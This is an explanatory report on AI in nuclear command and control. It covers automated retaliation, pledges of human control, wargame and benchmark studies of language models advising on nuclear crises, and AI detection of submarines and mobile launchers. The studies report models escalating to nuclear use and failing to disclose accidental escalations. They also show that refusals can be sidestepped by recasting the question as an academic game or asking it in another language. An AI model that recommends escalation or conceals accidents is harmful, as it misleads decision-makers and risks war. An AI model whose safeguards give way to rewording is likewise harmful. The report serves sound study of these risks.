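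In the F/A-18 case, according to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist, and a commander ordered the launchers to be made ready. Because the launchers were in automatic mode, this was enough to make them fire. People had chosen the mode and given the order, but nobody had decided at that moment to shoot.

Distrusting a machine can also lead to disaster. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The US Navy's investigation found that Aegis had recorded the plane climbing while crew members reported it descending. Better use of the software could have prevented the deaths.

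### Perimeter and automated retaliation

Some strategists have proposed giving machines a much larger role, so that retaliation follows even if an attack kills the leaders. The Soviet Union deployed the best-known system of this kind, Perimeter, in 1985. People often call it the Dead Hand, but the deployed version was only partly automatic. Former Soviet officers, whose accounts David Hoffman collected in *The Dead Hand* (2009), said it worked roughly as follows.

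1. In a crisis, the leadership switched the system on.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as ground shocks, light and radiation.
3. The system checked whether its links to the General Staff still worked. If they did, the General Staff kept control.
4. If the links were dead, authority to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
5. If the officers chose to act, they launched command rockets, which would fly over the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles.

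Soviet designers had also considered a version without the bunker officers, but the leadership rejected it. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter still existed, though little is known about its present form.

Perimeter's defenders argue that it made nuclear war less likely. An enemy would gain nothing by killing the Soviet leaders, because retaliation would follow anyway. Valery Yarynich, a colonel who worked on the system, explained that it also gave leaders time to wait. If they received an ambiguous warning, they could switch Perimeter on and hold fire, knowing that the Soviet Union would still retaliate if the attack was real. This is a serious argument, since the fear of losing the ability to retaliate is one of the main reasons to launch on warning. But it applies mostly to states that doubt their command system would survive, and much less to a state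 whose submarines can retaliate without a machine making the decision. The Soviet Union also kept Perimeter secret, so the system could have reassured Soviet leaders but hardly deterred anyone else.

In 2019 the American analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed that the United States build an AI-based equivalent of Perimeter, because faster and stealthier missiles were shortening the president's time to decide. Such a system would be much less safe than Perimeter if it launched on a warning of attack. Perimeter was designed to launch only after nuclear explosions, whose shock, flash and radiation can't be mimicked by a glint of sunlight. A machine that launched before impact would depend on warning systems that have raised false alarms before, and no person would check the alarm with radar stations.

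Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that using AI to automate nuclear launch could also make nuclear threats more effective. The reasoning goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe because carrying it out would be disastrous for the state that made it. If a machine will carry it out, the leader can no longer back down, and the other side has more reason to give way.

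*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested how British members of parliament and two samples of the British public responded to nuclear threats. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia that came with a nuclear threat. The threat was ambiguous in some versions, explicit but under human control in others, and automated in the rest. Automation could make the threat more credible and participants more willing to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz present this as a danger because an aggressor might find automation useful.

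The participants had nothing at stake, and they knew from the scenario that the automated system was real. An actual adversary could not be sure that the system was switched on or that its owner had no hidden way to turn it off. Real governments may also respond with threats of their own. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, alluded to the Dead Hand during an online quarrel with Donald Trump. A day later Trump cited Medvedev's statements when he announced that he was moving two nuclear submarines.

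Even a threat that works can raise the risk of war. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the target defies an ordinary nuclear threat 30% of the time, and that the state behind it then uses nuclear weapons in 2% of those cases. The chance of nuclear use is

30% × 2% = 0.6%

Now suppose automation cuts defiance to 10% but makes nuclear use certain if the other side defies the threat. The threat succeeds 90% of the time instead of 70%, but the chance of nuclear use rises from 0.6% to 10%. Automation would have to cut defiance below 0.6% to reduce the danger, even before counting malfunctions. A reckless leader might still accept the added risk because he gets his way more often and the other side's population bears much of that risk.

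### What states have promised

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" makes the pledge unusually broad, because it covers some of what happens before a decision. An early version of the American-led Political Declaration on military AI contained similar wording in February 2023, but the version governments endorsed that November left it out. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the declaration by October 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues. Under the declaration, states should still train personnel to reduce automation bias.

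Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first such statement by the leaders of the United States and China, and both governments published it. It did not commit them to any inspections or definitions.

Five weeks later, Biden signed the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which made it US policy that the military's use of AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards. These include the checks that an order is genuine and the principle that carrying out the president's decision requires positive human action. A statement of policy carries more weight than a communiqué, because a later Congress would have to replace it openly. But it sets no penalty, and it covers how forces carry out the president's decision far more than how he reaches it.

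The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. In its first paragraph, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the Assembly demands "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems until states eliminate nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia voted against the resolution, and every other nuclear-armed state either opposed it or abstained, as Mennesson and Harjani (2026) note in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*. The resolution is not legally binding.

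Their reasons are only partly on record. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes an American objection that a companion resolution, on military AI in general, could lead to "centralized control over a critical technology". It treats the American vote on 80/23 as part of the same outlook. The wording probably mattered as well. The Assembly demanded human control over entire command systems and tied that demand to nuclear disarmament, while Biden and Xi had spoken only of the decision to use the weapons. A government could want a human to decide on launch and still reject the broader demand and the link to disarmament.

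Diplomacy in 2026 added little detail. The Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) reports that the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, failed to address their connection with AI. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* records much wider support for a resolution on weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves, but that resolution is not a follow-up to 80/23.

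After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that the technology should not act autonomously in "major military actions". He does not mention nuclear weapons in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, though their use would surely count as major. Neither side has explained how the agreement would work, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Human involvement is also weaker than human control, and it did not prevent the F/A-18 accident, in which a commander was involved.

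At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on all nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons under human control. All nine of those countries boycotted the conference, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press report.

### What human control rules out

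The table applies a literal reading of three of these texts to five possible arrangements. These readings are interpretations, because none of the texts defines its terms precisely enough to settle the harder cases.

| Arrangement | Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | US defence act for 2025 | Resolution 80/23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software launches when sensors report an attack | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
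| A leader arms a machine in advance, and it launches if he is killed | Unclear, since a human decided beforehand | Ruled out | Probably ruled out |
| Officers in a bunker decide after the leaders are dead, as with Perimeter | Allowed | Allowed if the president authorised them in advance | Probably allowed |
| A president has one minute to accept an AI recommendation | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear |
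| AI picks the reports and options that a president sees | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear |

All three texts rule out a machine that starts a nuclear war by itself, which few governments are known to want, but they leave most of the realistic cases open. A state could keep the promise as written and still have a president who approves whatever an AI system recommends. The promise still has some value, because it would make a fully automatic system harder to justify at home and would give officers grounds to object to one.

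A stricter rule could ban AI from anything that informs the decision. That would rule out a classifier that might have recognised the sunlit clouds behind the 1983 false alarm, as well as the rule-based software that warning systems have used for decades. The 2022 pledge by the United States, Britain and France avoids this by requiring human control and involvement at each critical step without banning software at those steps. But nobody has published a list of the critical steps or explained how much involvement is enough.

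### Making the promise checkable

Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show whether an officer questioned an AI's recommendation or simply approved it. No nuclear state would let a rival inspect its command software, and even if one did, an update could change the software the next day. Most proposals therefore start with voluntary disclosure or checks inside each country.

Sarah Shoker and colleagues published the proceedings of a 2023 workshop on confidence-building measures for AI. Participants suggested that governments share reports of AI incidents, publish descriptions of what a system is for and how it fails, mark AI-generated content, and hold joint exercises. Marking content would help reduce the risk Shanahan raised, that readers may not know a language model drafted an assessment. None of these measures would catch a government that lied, but shared incident reports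 could warn other governments about faults their own systems might have.

Domestic law can go further because legislators control budgets and can question officers. In 2023, members of the US Congress introduced a bill that would have barred federal money for any nuclear launch by an autonomous system without "meaningful human control", but it did not pass. Under a spending ban, auditors could look, for example, for a contract for software that can send a launch order, but the ban would not cover a program that only ranks the president's options.

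Commanders could test this by planting wrong recommendations in drills, much as the aircraft experiments did, and counting how often staff follow them. By the rule of thumb used earlier for false alarms, if staff followed none of 60 independent planted errors, that would show with 95% confidence that they follow such advice at most 5% of the time. Running that many drills is realistic. The drills could also record how many minutes the decision-maker had after the briefing, and whether anyone could reach the sensor stations without going through the software. People who know they are in a drill may be unusually alert, so the results would probably understate how often they would follow wrong advice in a real crisis. A president would also have to take part, since training the staff doesn't remove the president's own bias.

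Governments have forums for discussing such measures. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the United States and China agreed to the channel in September 2026, and the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports plans for talks among the three largest nuclear powers. As a modest first step, each country could state in writing which actions between a sensor reading and a launch order require a human, and what that person must be able to see and refuse.

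## How language models behave in simulated nuclear crises

Drills with planted errors would show how often officers follow wrong advice, but not how often a language model would give it. Researchers study the models themselves using written questions about imaginary crises and wargames, simulated conflicts in which players decide what each side does. Two studies from 2026 seem to contradict each other: in one, at least one side reached the level of nuclear use in almost every game, while in the other, no model recommended nuclear use in as many as 2% of its answers.

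### The first experiments

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues put eight copies of one language model in charge of eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each day the copies exchanged messages and each chose up to three actions from a list that ran from trade agreements to a full nuclear attack. A separate model then described the consequences. The researchers tested five models, running each one ten times from each of three starting situations: a calm world, an invasion and a cyberattack.

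GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 launched roughly one nuclear attack per simulation, which was 0.13 to 0.21% of the more than 500 actions the eight countries took in two weeks. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm, launched about 20 per simulation. Its justification for one of them included the words "We have it! Let's use it."

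Every model escalated at the start, even in the calm scenario, and every model built up its armed forces. Some simulations also escalated suddenly from one day to the next, in ways the researchers could not predict. The researchers suspect the training data caused the escalation, because scholars write more about how conflicts escalate than about how they calm down, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

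*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso et al., 2024) compared language models with people, which most of this research does not do. In a war game, 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, advised a US president during a confrontation with Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. Three OpenAI models then simulated such teams in the same scenario. The game offered conventional strikes but no nuclear ones.

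This study's results are mixed, though other researchers sometimes cite it as showing that models are more aggressive than experts. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for the newer GPT-4o. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. But after choosing de-escalatory actions in the first round, the models were more likely to take aggressive ones in the second. This happened 65% of the time for human teams, 73% for GPT-4 and about 85% for the other two models. Because there were so few human teams, the 65% figure has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way.

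The models also imitated people poorly. Lamparth and colleagues described every member of a simulated team as a strict pacifist, then as an aggressive sociopath, and the recommendations did not change significantly. The simulated advisers rarely disagreed with each other, so a staff that used such a model to rehearse a debate among advisers would hear few opposing views.

### A tournament of nuclear crises

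In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Each turn, a model first assessed the crisis and predicted its opponent's next move. It then signaled what it intended to do and separately chose an action, which could be different. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities. The side that escalated further generally gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game.

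Payne also built accidents into the simulation. Any action at the nuclear level, even a threat, had a 5 to 15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe. Only the side that had the accident knew it was accidental.

The table shows how far each model went. Each had 14 appearances, because a game against itself counts twice.

| Model | Nuclear signalling or beyond | Tactical nuclear use or beyond | Threat to destroy cities or beyond | All-out nuclear war |
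|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 (100%) | 12 (86%) | 9 (64%) | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 (100%) | 11 (79%) | 4 (29%) | 1 (7%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 (93%) | 9 (64%) | 5 (36%) | 2 (14%) |

Payne uses 95% for two different results, which makes it easy to misquote. In 95% of games (20 of 21), both sides at least signalled that they might use nuclear weapons. At least one side reached tactical use, meaning a limited strike on a military target, in 95% of games too. Both figures fit the table, but neither means that 95% of games ended in all-out nuclear war, or that models chose nuclear weapons in 95% of their decisions.

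Even the count of nuclear use is probably a little too high. It includes every action ranked above a tactical strike, but two of those actions are only threats to destroy major cities, the second being a last warning. According to Payne, models made such threats three times before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so a few of the counted games may have involved no nuclear explosion.

**Deadlines.** GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use more often, and won more often, when a game had a deadline. In games without one, it reached tactical use in 1 of 6 appearances and lost all four games against other models. In games with one, it reached tactical use in all 8 and won 6. One of these games was a contest for mineral deposits, which would all go to whoever held more territory after turn 15. GPT-5.2 was behind on the final turn, reasoned that "there is no future turn to recover", launched a tactical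 nuclear strike and won.

Payne concludes that safety training gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation, which time pressure can overcome. This is plausible, but Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story around it. The deadline scenarios were more alarming than the others. In one, the players were told that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate", and in another that all options had to be considered because defeat meant the end of the nation's independence. A fixed last turn also removes the main reason for restraint, because the opponent can't retaliate afterwards. A real crisis can have a deadline, such as an ultimatum, but the other side can still retaliate after it passes.

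Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them. The most accommodating action they chose was returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of choices. Payne finds this alarming, but the rules make it less surprising. Conceding while the opponent pressed on would lose territory, and the scenarios included warnings that looking weak would invite further challenges. The models also could not bargain for something in return for a concession, as John F. Kennedy did in 1962 when he secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

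**All-out war.** GPT-5.2 never chose all-out nuclear war, and the accident rule caused both of its cases in the table. In one, it had chosen a final warning, and in the other, tactical strikes that it described as limited to military targets. Some of the paper's footnotes describe these outcomes as deliberate, but the main text makes clear that they were not. Gemini did deliberately choose all-out war, on turn 4 of a game in which an enemy first strike might be only hours away.

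Accidents were far more common than in any real arsenal. A player who spends ten turns at the nuclear level, with a 10% risk of an accident on each turn, has a 65% chance of at least one, and 18 of the 21 games had one. The instructions prompted the models to consider telling the opponent about an accident, but none ever said that an escalation had been unintended, and opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. If a model drafted messages between governments in a crisis and failed to disclose an accident, a technical fault could lead to war.

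Nuclear escalation seldom made the other side back down. After a model chose tactical nuclear use or something more severe, its opponent de-escalated on the next turn in 14% of cases according to one part of the paper and 18% according to another.

### A benchmark of nuclear advice

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice questions instead of a game. Researchers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI wrote 151 scenarios. They turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country that receives the advice and adding sentences that raise the pressure. Eight models answered each prompt five times, for a total of 380,560 answers.

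Half of the scenarios (76) are about escalation. In one, China has destroyed half of the American nuclear arsenal with conventional strikes, and the model has to recommend one of three US responses: no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. The results below are shares of the about 237,000 answers to the escalation scenarios.

| Model | No escalation | Nuclear threat | Nuclear use | Prompts with the same answer in all five runs |
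|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 9.9% | 0% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38% | 19.6% | 0.8% | 25% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 55% | 7.7% | 0.7% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 11.3% | 1.9% | 72% |
| GLM-4.7 | 32% | 21.9% | 1.0% | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36% | 15.1% | under 0.01% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40% | 9.0% | 0.7% | 36% |
| Qwen3 | 45% | 14.6% | 0.9% | 37% |

Nuclear threats and nuclear use together made up from 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM) of answers. Random choice would have produced 40%, split evenly between threats and use, so all eight models clearly avoided the nuclear options, though they avoided threats much less than use. Jensen and colleagues worry that software that suggests nuclear threats this readily could help make such threats seem normal.

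The share of nuclear threats and use varied widely with the country the model was advising. Across all models, it was 9.6% for the United States, 12.3% for China, 16.9% for Russia, 19.9% for Pakistan and 31.1% for North Korea. GLM's share varied most, from 9.5% for Israel to 55% for North Korea. Some of this variation may be sensible, since Pakistan's real strategy includes threatening early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Many answers about China mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

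Added pressure had a smaller effect. Jensen and colleagues added a sentence saying that the country's survival was at stake and another raising the option of a strategic nuclear strike. This increased the share of nuclear answers by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change.

Models often gave different answers to the same prompt. A model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of escalation prompts, and on 24% it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The researchers shuffled the order of the options each time, which may explain some of the inconsistency, but a model whose recommendation depends on that order is also an unreliable adviser.

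The models' behaviour in a crisis also poorly predicted their advice on other nuclear questions. Claude was among the least forceful models on escalation, but it advised against cooperating with arms control agreements more often than five of the other seven models. Every model advised countries against building nuclear weapons at least 99% of the time.

### Why the two results are so far apart

GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use in 64% of its appearances in Payne's tournament but recommended nuclear use in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. Both studies tested the same model, so differences between models can't explain that gap.

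Part of it comes from counting games in one study and single answers in the other. If a player has a chance *q* of using nuclear weapons on each turn, and the turns are independent, the chance of using them at least once in *n* turns is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. At 2% a turn, roughly Gemini's rate in the benchmark, a player would use nuclear weapons in 28% of games. The tournament also looks less extreme when we count individual choices. Payne reports 28 choices of tactical nuclear use or beyond that were followed by another turn. Even if both sides had also made such a choice on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 of roughly 650 choices, or 11%.

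Repetition can't explain GPT-5.2's results, though. At 1 in 10,000 per turn, it would have used nuclear weapons in about 0.2% of games.

The rules of the tournament probably explain much of the rest. Players won by gaining territory, which they did by escalating further than their opponent. Nuclear weapons wore down both sides' forces, but the score did not include dead civilians, fallout or the loss of allies. Players also had a reason to use tactical nuclear weapons before threatening to destroy cities, because such a threat earned little territory until one side had used a tactical weapon, and much more afterward. The benchmark, by contrast, has no score, so a model loses nothing by recommending restraint.

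The models also had different roles, advising on nuclear decisions in the benchmark and playing leaders with personalities in the tournament. One of these leaders was unpredictable, dramatic and very tolerant of risk. Some of the aggression may have come from playing the characters well. Claude, for example, justified a threat to destroy cities by citing an instruction that "this opportunity may not come again".

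But the scoring and roles were the same in the games without a deadline, where GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use only once in six appearances. Something about the deadline scenarios must therefore have changed its behavior, either the final turn or the more alarming story. Running the mineral contest with and without a deadline, and then with a heavy penalty for nuclear use, would help distinguish these explanations. Other researchers could do this fairly cheaply with Payne's published code.

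Multiple-choice prompts may slightly exaggerate how often models would suggest a nuclear threat if they could write freely. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation. Across all topics, models proposed 40 alternatives, only one of which had a nuclear element. The alternatives often mixed the listed options, such as diplomacy backed by pressure.

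### What this says about advice to real leaders

Neither study had people answer the same questions or play the same game. This omission matters most for Payne's claim that the taboo against nuclear use does little to restrain the models. Human players might also use nuclear weapons readily in a game that rewards territory and has no casualties. The taboo isn't absolute among the public, either. In a 2017 survey experiment by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, most Americans approved of a nuclear strike on an Iranian city if it would save the lives of 20,000 American soldiers. Leaders may well be more cautious than the public, but showing that models are less cautious than leaders would require comparing them with experienced officials.

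These simulated crises also have no agreed right answer. If an enemy has destroyed half of a country's nuclear weapons, many strategists would consider a nuclear threat a reasonable response. A model that recommends such a threat may be repeating standard doctrine.

The benchmark's evidence of inconsistency doesn't have this weakness, because it comes from comparing a model's answers only with each other. Going by the benchmark, an officer who put a crisis to DeepSeek once would get an answer involving a nuclear threat or nuclear use about 20% of the time. If the officer asked five times, at least one answer would be nuclear on at least 42% of prompts. Someone who already favoured a nuclear threat could keep asking until the model recommended one, then tell the president that the AI system agreed.

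The differences between countries could also appear in a model's forecasts, which the benchmark did not test. An American headquarters is unlikely to ask a model what North Korea should do in its own interest, but it might well ask what North Korea will do. If the model's forecasts resemble its advice, they would make North Korea look much more willing to use nuclear weapons than the United States in the same position. That difference could be accurate, or it could be a stereotype from the training data. If a stereotype reached the intelligence assessment, it would make a false alarm easier to believe.

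Models' refusals to answer questions about nuclear strikes offer little protection. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. All nine models in the study answered when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. In the benchmark, which told models that they were advisers, they refused only six times in 380,560 answers. Some models also recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. A safeguard that depends on the wording or language of the question would probably fail in ordinary use by a military staff.

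These models are all now out of date, and the results may not apply to their successors. In Lamparth and colleagues' study, the newest model resembled the experts least, so a newer model isn't necessarily closer to human judgement. A military system would also have its own instructions, classified documents and software tools, any of which could change its recommendations. Jensen and colleagues therefore argue for testing each system separately, in the form people will use.

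The most useful experiment would give some teams of officials a language model during a simulated crisis, withhold it from others, and compare their decisions. It would capture the effects of automation bias as well as the model's own tendencies, and could also reveal benefits, such as advice that dissuades a frightened team from attacking. The experiment would have to be large. If 10% of teams would use nuclear weapons without a model and 20% with one, the standard formula for comparing two proportions gives about 200 teams per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the average team size in Lamparth and colleagues' study, that is nearly 1,800 experts, more than eight times as many as they recruited.

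## Whether AI could expose submarines and mobile missiles

Modern warheads are accurate enough to destroy most missile silos, so a secure second strike depends on weapons that an enemy can't find. Britain keeps all of its nuclear weapons on submarines. Russia and China also use submarines and carry other missiles on large trucks that can leave their bases in a crisis. AI could undermine these forces by helping an enemy find them.

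No single sensor can reliably follow submarines or mobile missiles, so most proposals combine data from several kinds. Radar satellites image the roads, other satellites locate radio transmitters, underwater microphones pick up machinery noise, and companies sell daily pictures of almost the whole planet. Software could match a truck-sized object in a radar image to a radio signal from further down the same road, estimate where the truck will be next, and point another satellite there. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the United States probably already collects more of this data than its analysts can examine. AI is well suited to clearing that backlog, but it helps much less where data is missing.

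### Mobile launchers

Satellite photographs need daylight and fairly clear skies, which coincide over land about 30% of the time. Using 2021 weather, Fetter and Sankaran (2024) found in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* that satellites could have photographed two American submarine bases and two bomber bases all at once less than 1% of the time. An attacker who wants to watch every base at once needs radar, which works at night and through cloud.

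Radar coverage used to be far too expensive. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that 21 radar satellites would cost $33–46 billion to design and build, and could image a given area only 20–40% of the time at one-metre resolution. Reaching 75% would have taken 88 satellites, with each extra one costing about $1 billion. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds small radar satellites for $5–10 million each. But these cover only about a hundredth as much ground per orbit as the satellites in the 2007 study, so the price per square kilometre may have fallen by only half or less. Small satellites can image any one place frequently, though, and Fetter and Sankaran think hundreds or thousands of them could watch the Earth's surface persistently.

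The time between looks matters because launchers move. Take a launcher that drives at 60 km/h in an unknown direction, and a warhead that destroys any launcher within 4 km (both round numbers chosen for the example):

| Time since the last sighting | Area where the launcher could be | Warheads needed to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 310 km² | about 6 |
| 30 minutes | 2,800 km² | about 56 |
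| 4 hours | 181,000 km² | about 3,600 |

A missile fired on a low path from a submarine 2,000 km away takes roughly ten minutes to arrive, and an intercontinental missile takes roughly 30. Visits by the 21 sharpest satellites of the imaging company Planet are four hours apart on average. Real launchers mostly keep to roads, which would greatly shrink the areas they could reach in these times. Still, the area grows with the square of the time, so AI that shortens analysis by 20 minutes could let an attacker use dozens fewer warheads. The area also grows with the square of the launcher's speed, so the defender can quadruple it by driving twice as fast.

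The software must also distinguish launchers from ordinary traffic. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and 500,000 similar lorries. A classifier that recognises every launcher but mistakes one lorry in 1,000 for a launcher will report 600 launchers, of which 500 are lorries. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile that would have been much harder for an attacker to identify, because its vehicle looked from outside like a common lorry.

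Recognition programs can also fail when new data differ from their training data. In a US Air Force experiment, engineers trained a program to recognise a missile using a sensor at an oblique angle, then tested it on several missiles using a different sensor almost directly above them. The program was right about 25% of the time but reported a 90% success rate. A country hiding its weapons would deliberately cause larger changes than that, and would probably avoid using its best deceptions in peacetime exercises, so an attacker could not train a program on them.

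MacDonald's *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* modelled how a combination of several kinds of sensor might track mobile launchers, and found that simple changes in how crews operate can easily keep the launchers survivable today. His doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, reached a similar conclusion about space-based radar, because countermeasures to it are cheap or already available.

These findings apply to launchers that have left their bases. Pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China keep their launchers in garrisons at known locations in peacetime. A surprise attack would not need to track them. AI that detected early signs of dispersal could therefore be more dangerous than AI that followed launchers on the road, because the attacker would know when the last chance to strike them in their garrisons was about to pass.

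### Submarines

Radio waves, including radar, barely penetrate seawater, so navies search for submarines mostly by sound. Modern submarines are so quiet that a British one and a French one collided in the Atlantic in 2009. American missile submarines can patrol tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean.

Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, explains why searching for them is slow even with an ideal sensor. A searcher who sweeps an area once will find anything that stays still, but a submarine can move into water that the searcher has already covered. If *T* is the time needed for one full sweep, the standard formula for random search is

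chance of finding the submarine by time *t* = 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*)

which gives 63% after one sweep, 95% after three and 99% after 4.6. If ten submarines are at sea, three sweeps have only a 60% chance of finding them all, and the attacker must keep track of the ones it found early.

False alarms make it harder to find submarines. A search of a large, noisy area involves thousands or millions of decisions an hour about whether a sound is a submarine. At a million decisions an hour, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 produces 100 false contacts every hour, and tracking software can link them into convincing false tracks. Stefanick notes that once false alarms become dense enough, such software can lose its targets even with unlimited computing power. AI could help by separating submarines from noise more accurately, but it can't recover a sound too faint for the sensor to record.

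Submarines also disturb the sea surface, and optimists about detection hope that satellites could spot these disturbances. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) proposes dense constellations of radar and laser satellites to find submarines, and underwater drones to follow them. According to Fetter and Sankaran, a shallow, fast submarine makes waves of 10 to 20 cm, which radar might detect if the operator already knew where to point it. A submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres makes no detectable surface waves. The proposed lasers might reach 200 metres down in clear weather, but Stefanick finds that nobody has demonstrated a space-based sensor with the detection rate, false alarm rate and revisit time that tracking would require. Drones generally lack the endurance to follow a nuclear submarine for months, and they risk revealing themselves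 when they report its position.

Russian and Chinese submarines are easier to find than American ones. During the Cold War, the US Navy followed many Soviet missile submarines from port, and a former commander of its Pacific Fleet recalled that he knew "exactly where they were". But newer Russian boats are much quieter, and the United States has fewer attack submarines to follow them with. It had 96 in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 and 50 in 2022.

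Russia and China now keep their missile submarines mostly in "bastions", seas near home that their ships, aircraft and sensors protect. An American submarine that enters a bastion is searching while others search for it. If the defenders' sensors would find it at an average rate *a*, and it would find its target at a rate *b*, the chance that the defenders succeed first is

*a* / (*a* + *b*)

If the defenders have enough seabed sensors to make their rate of success, *a*, four times their opponent's rate, *b*, they succeed first 80% of the time. Better AI would increase both rates, but sensors are much easier to install and maintain near home than off an enemy's coast. This is the main reason Stefanick expects submarines to remain a reliable second-strike force for at least 20 years.

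Others are less confident. The former NATO official Rose Gottemoeller argued in *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) that ubiquitous sensors and big-data analysis are making retaliatory forces vulnerable. CSIS's *The Future of Submarine Second Strike and the Balance of Stability* describes submarines getting quieter while detection improves, and treats the outcome as uncertain. But the physical evidence from Stefanick and from Fetter and Sankaran is quite specific, and a general trend towards more sensors doesn't refute it.

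### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

An attacker who wants to escape retaliation has to destroy nearly everything at once. If it destroys each of *n* launchers with probability *p*, and the outcomes are independent, then

chance that none survives = *p*^*n*

For 100 launchers:

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance that none survives | Average number of survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.003% | 10 |
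| 0.99 | 37% | 1 |
| 0.999 | 90% | 0.1 |

To have a 95% chance of destroying all 100 launchers, an attacker needs a 99.95% chance of destroying each one. The attacker must find the launcher, still know where it is when the warhead arrives, and have a missile that works. If there were four such steps and each succeeded 99% of the time, the attacker would have about a 96% chance of destroying each launcher and less than a 2% chance of destroying all 100.

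Small arsenals are much more exposed. An attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each launcher has a 90% chance of destroying all ten in a ten-launcher arsenal, so a tool far from good enough to use against Russia might work against North Korea.

Real failures would be linked, because one new kind of camouflage could fool the classifier everywhere. Imagine a 95% chance that the system works as designed and destroys each launcher with probability 0.999, and a 5% chance that the enemy has found such camouflage and that probability drops to 0.5. The average is about 97.4% per launcher. If failures were independent, that average would give only a 7% chance of destroying all 100 launchers. With the shared failure, the chance is 86%, but there is also a 5% chance that the camouflage works and about 50 launchers survive. Improving the classifier's ordinary accuracy would not remove that risk, and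 nobody can test the whole system against the real target beforehand.

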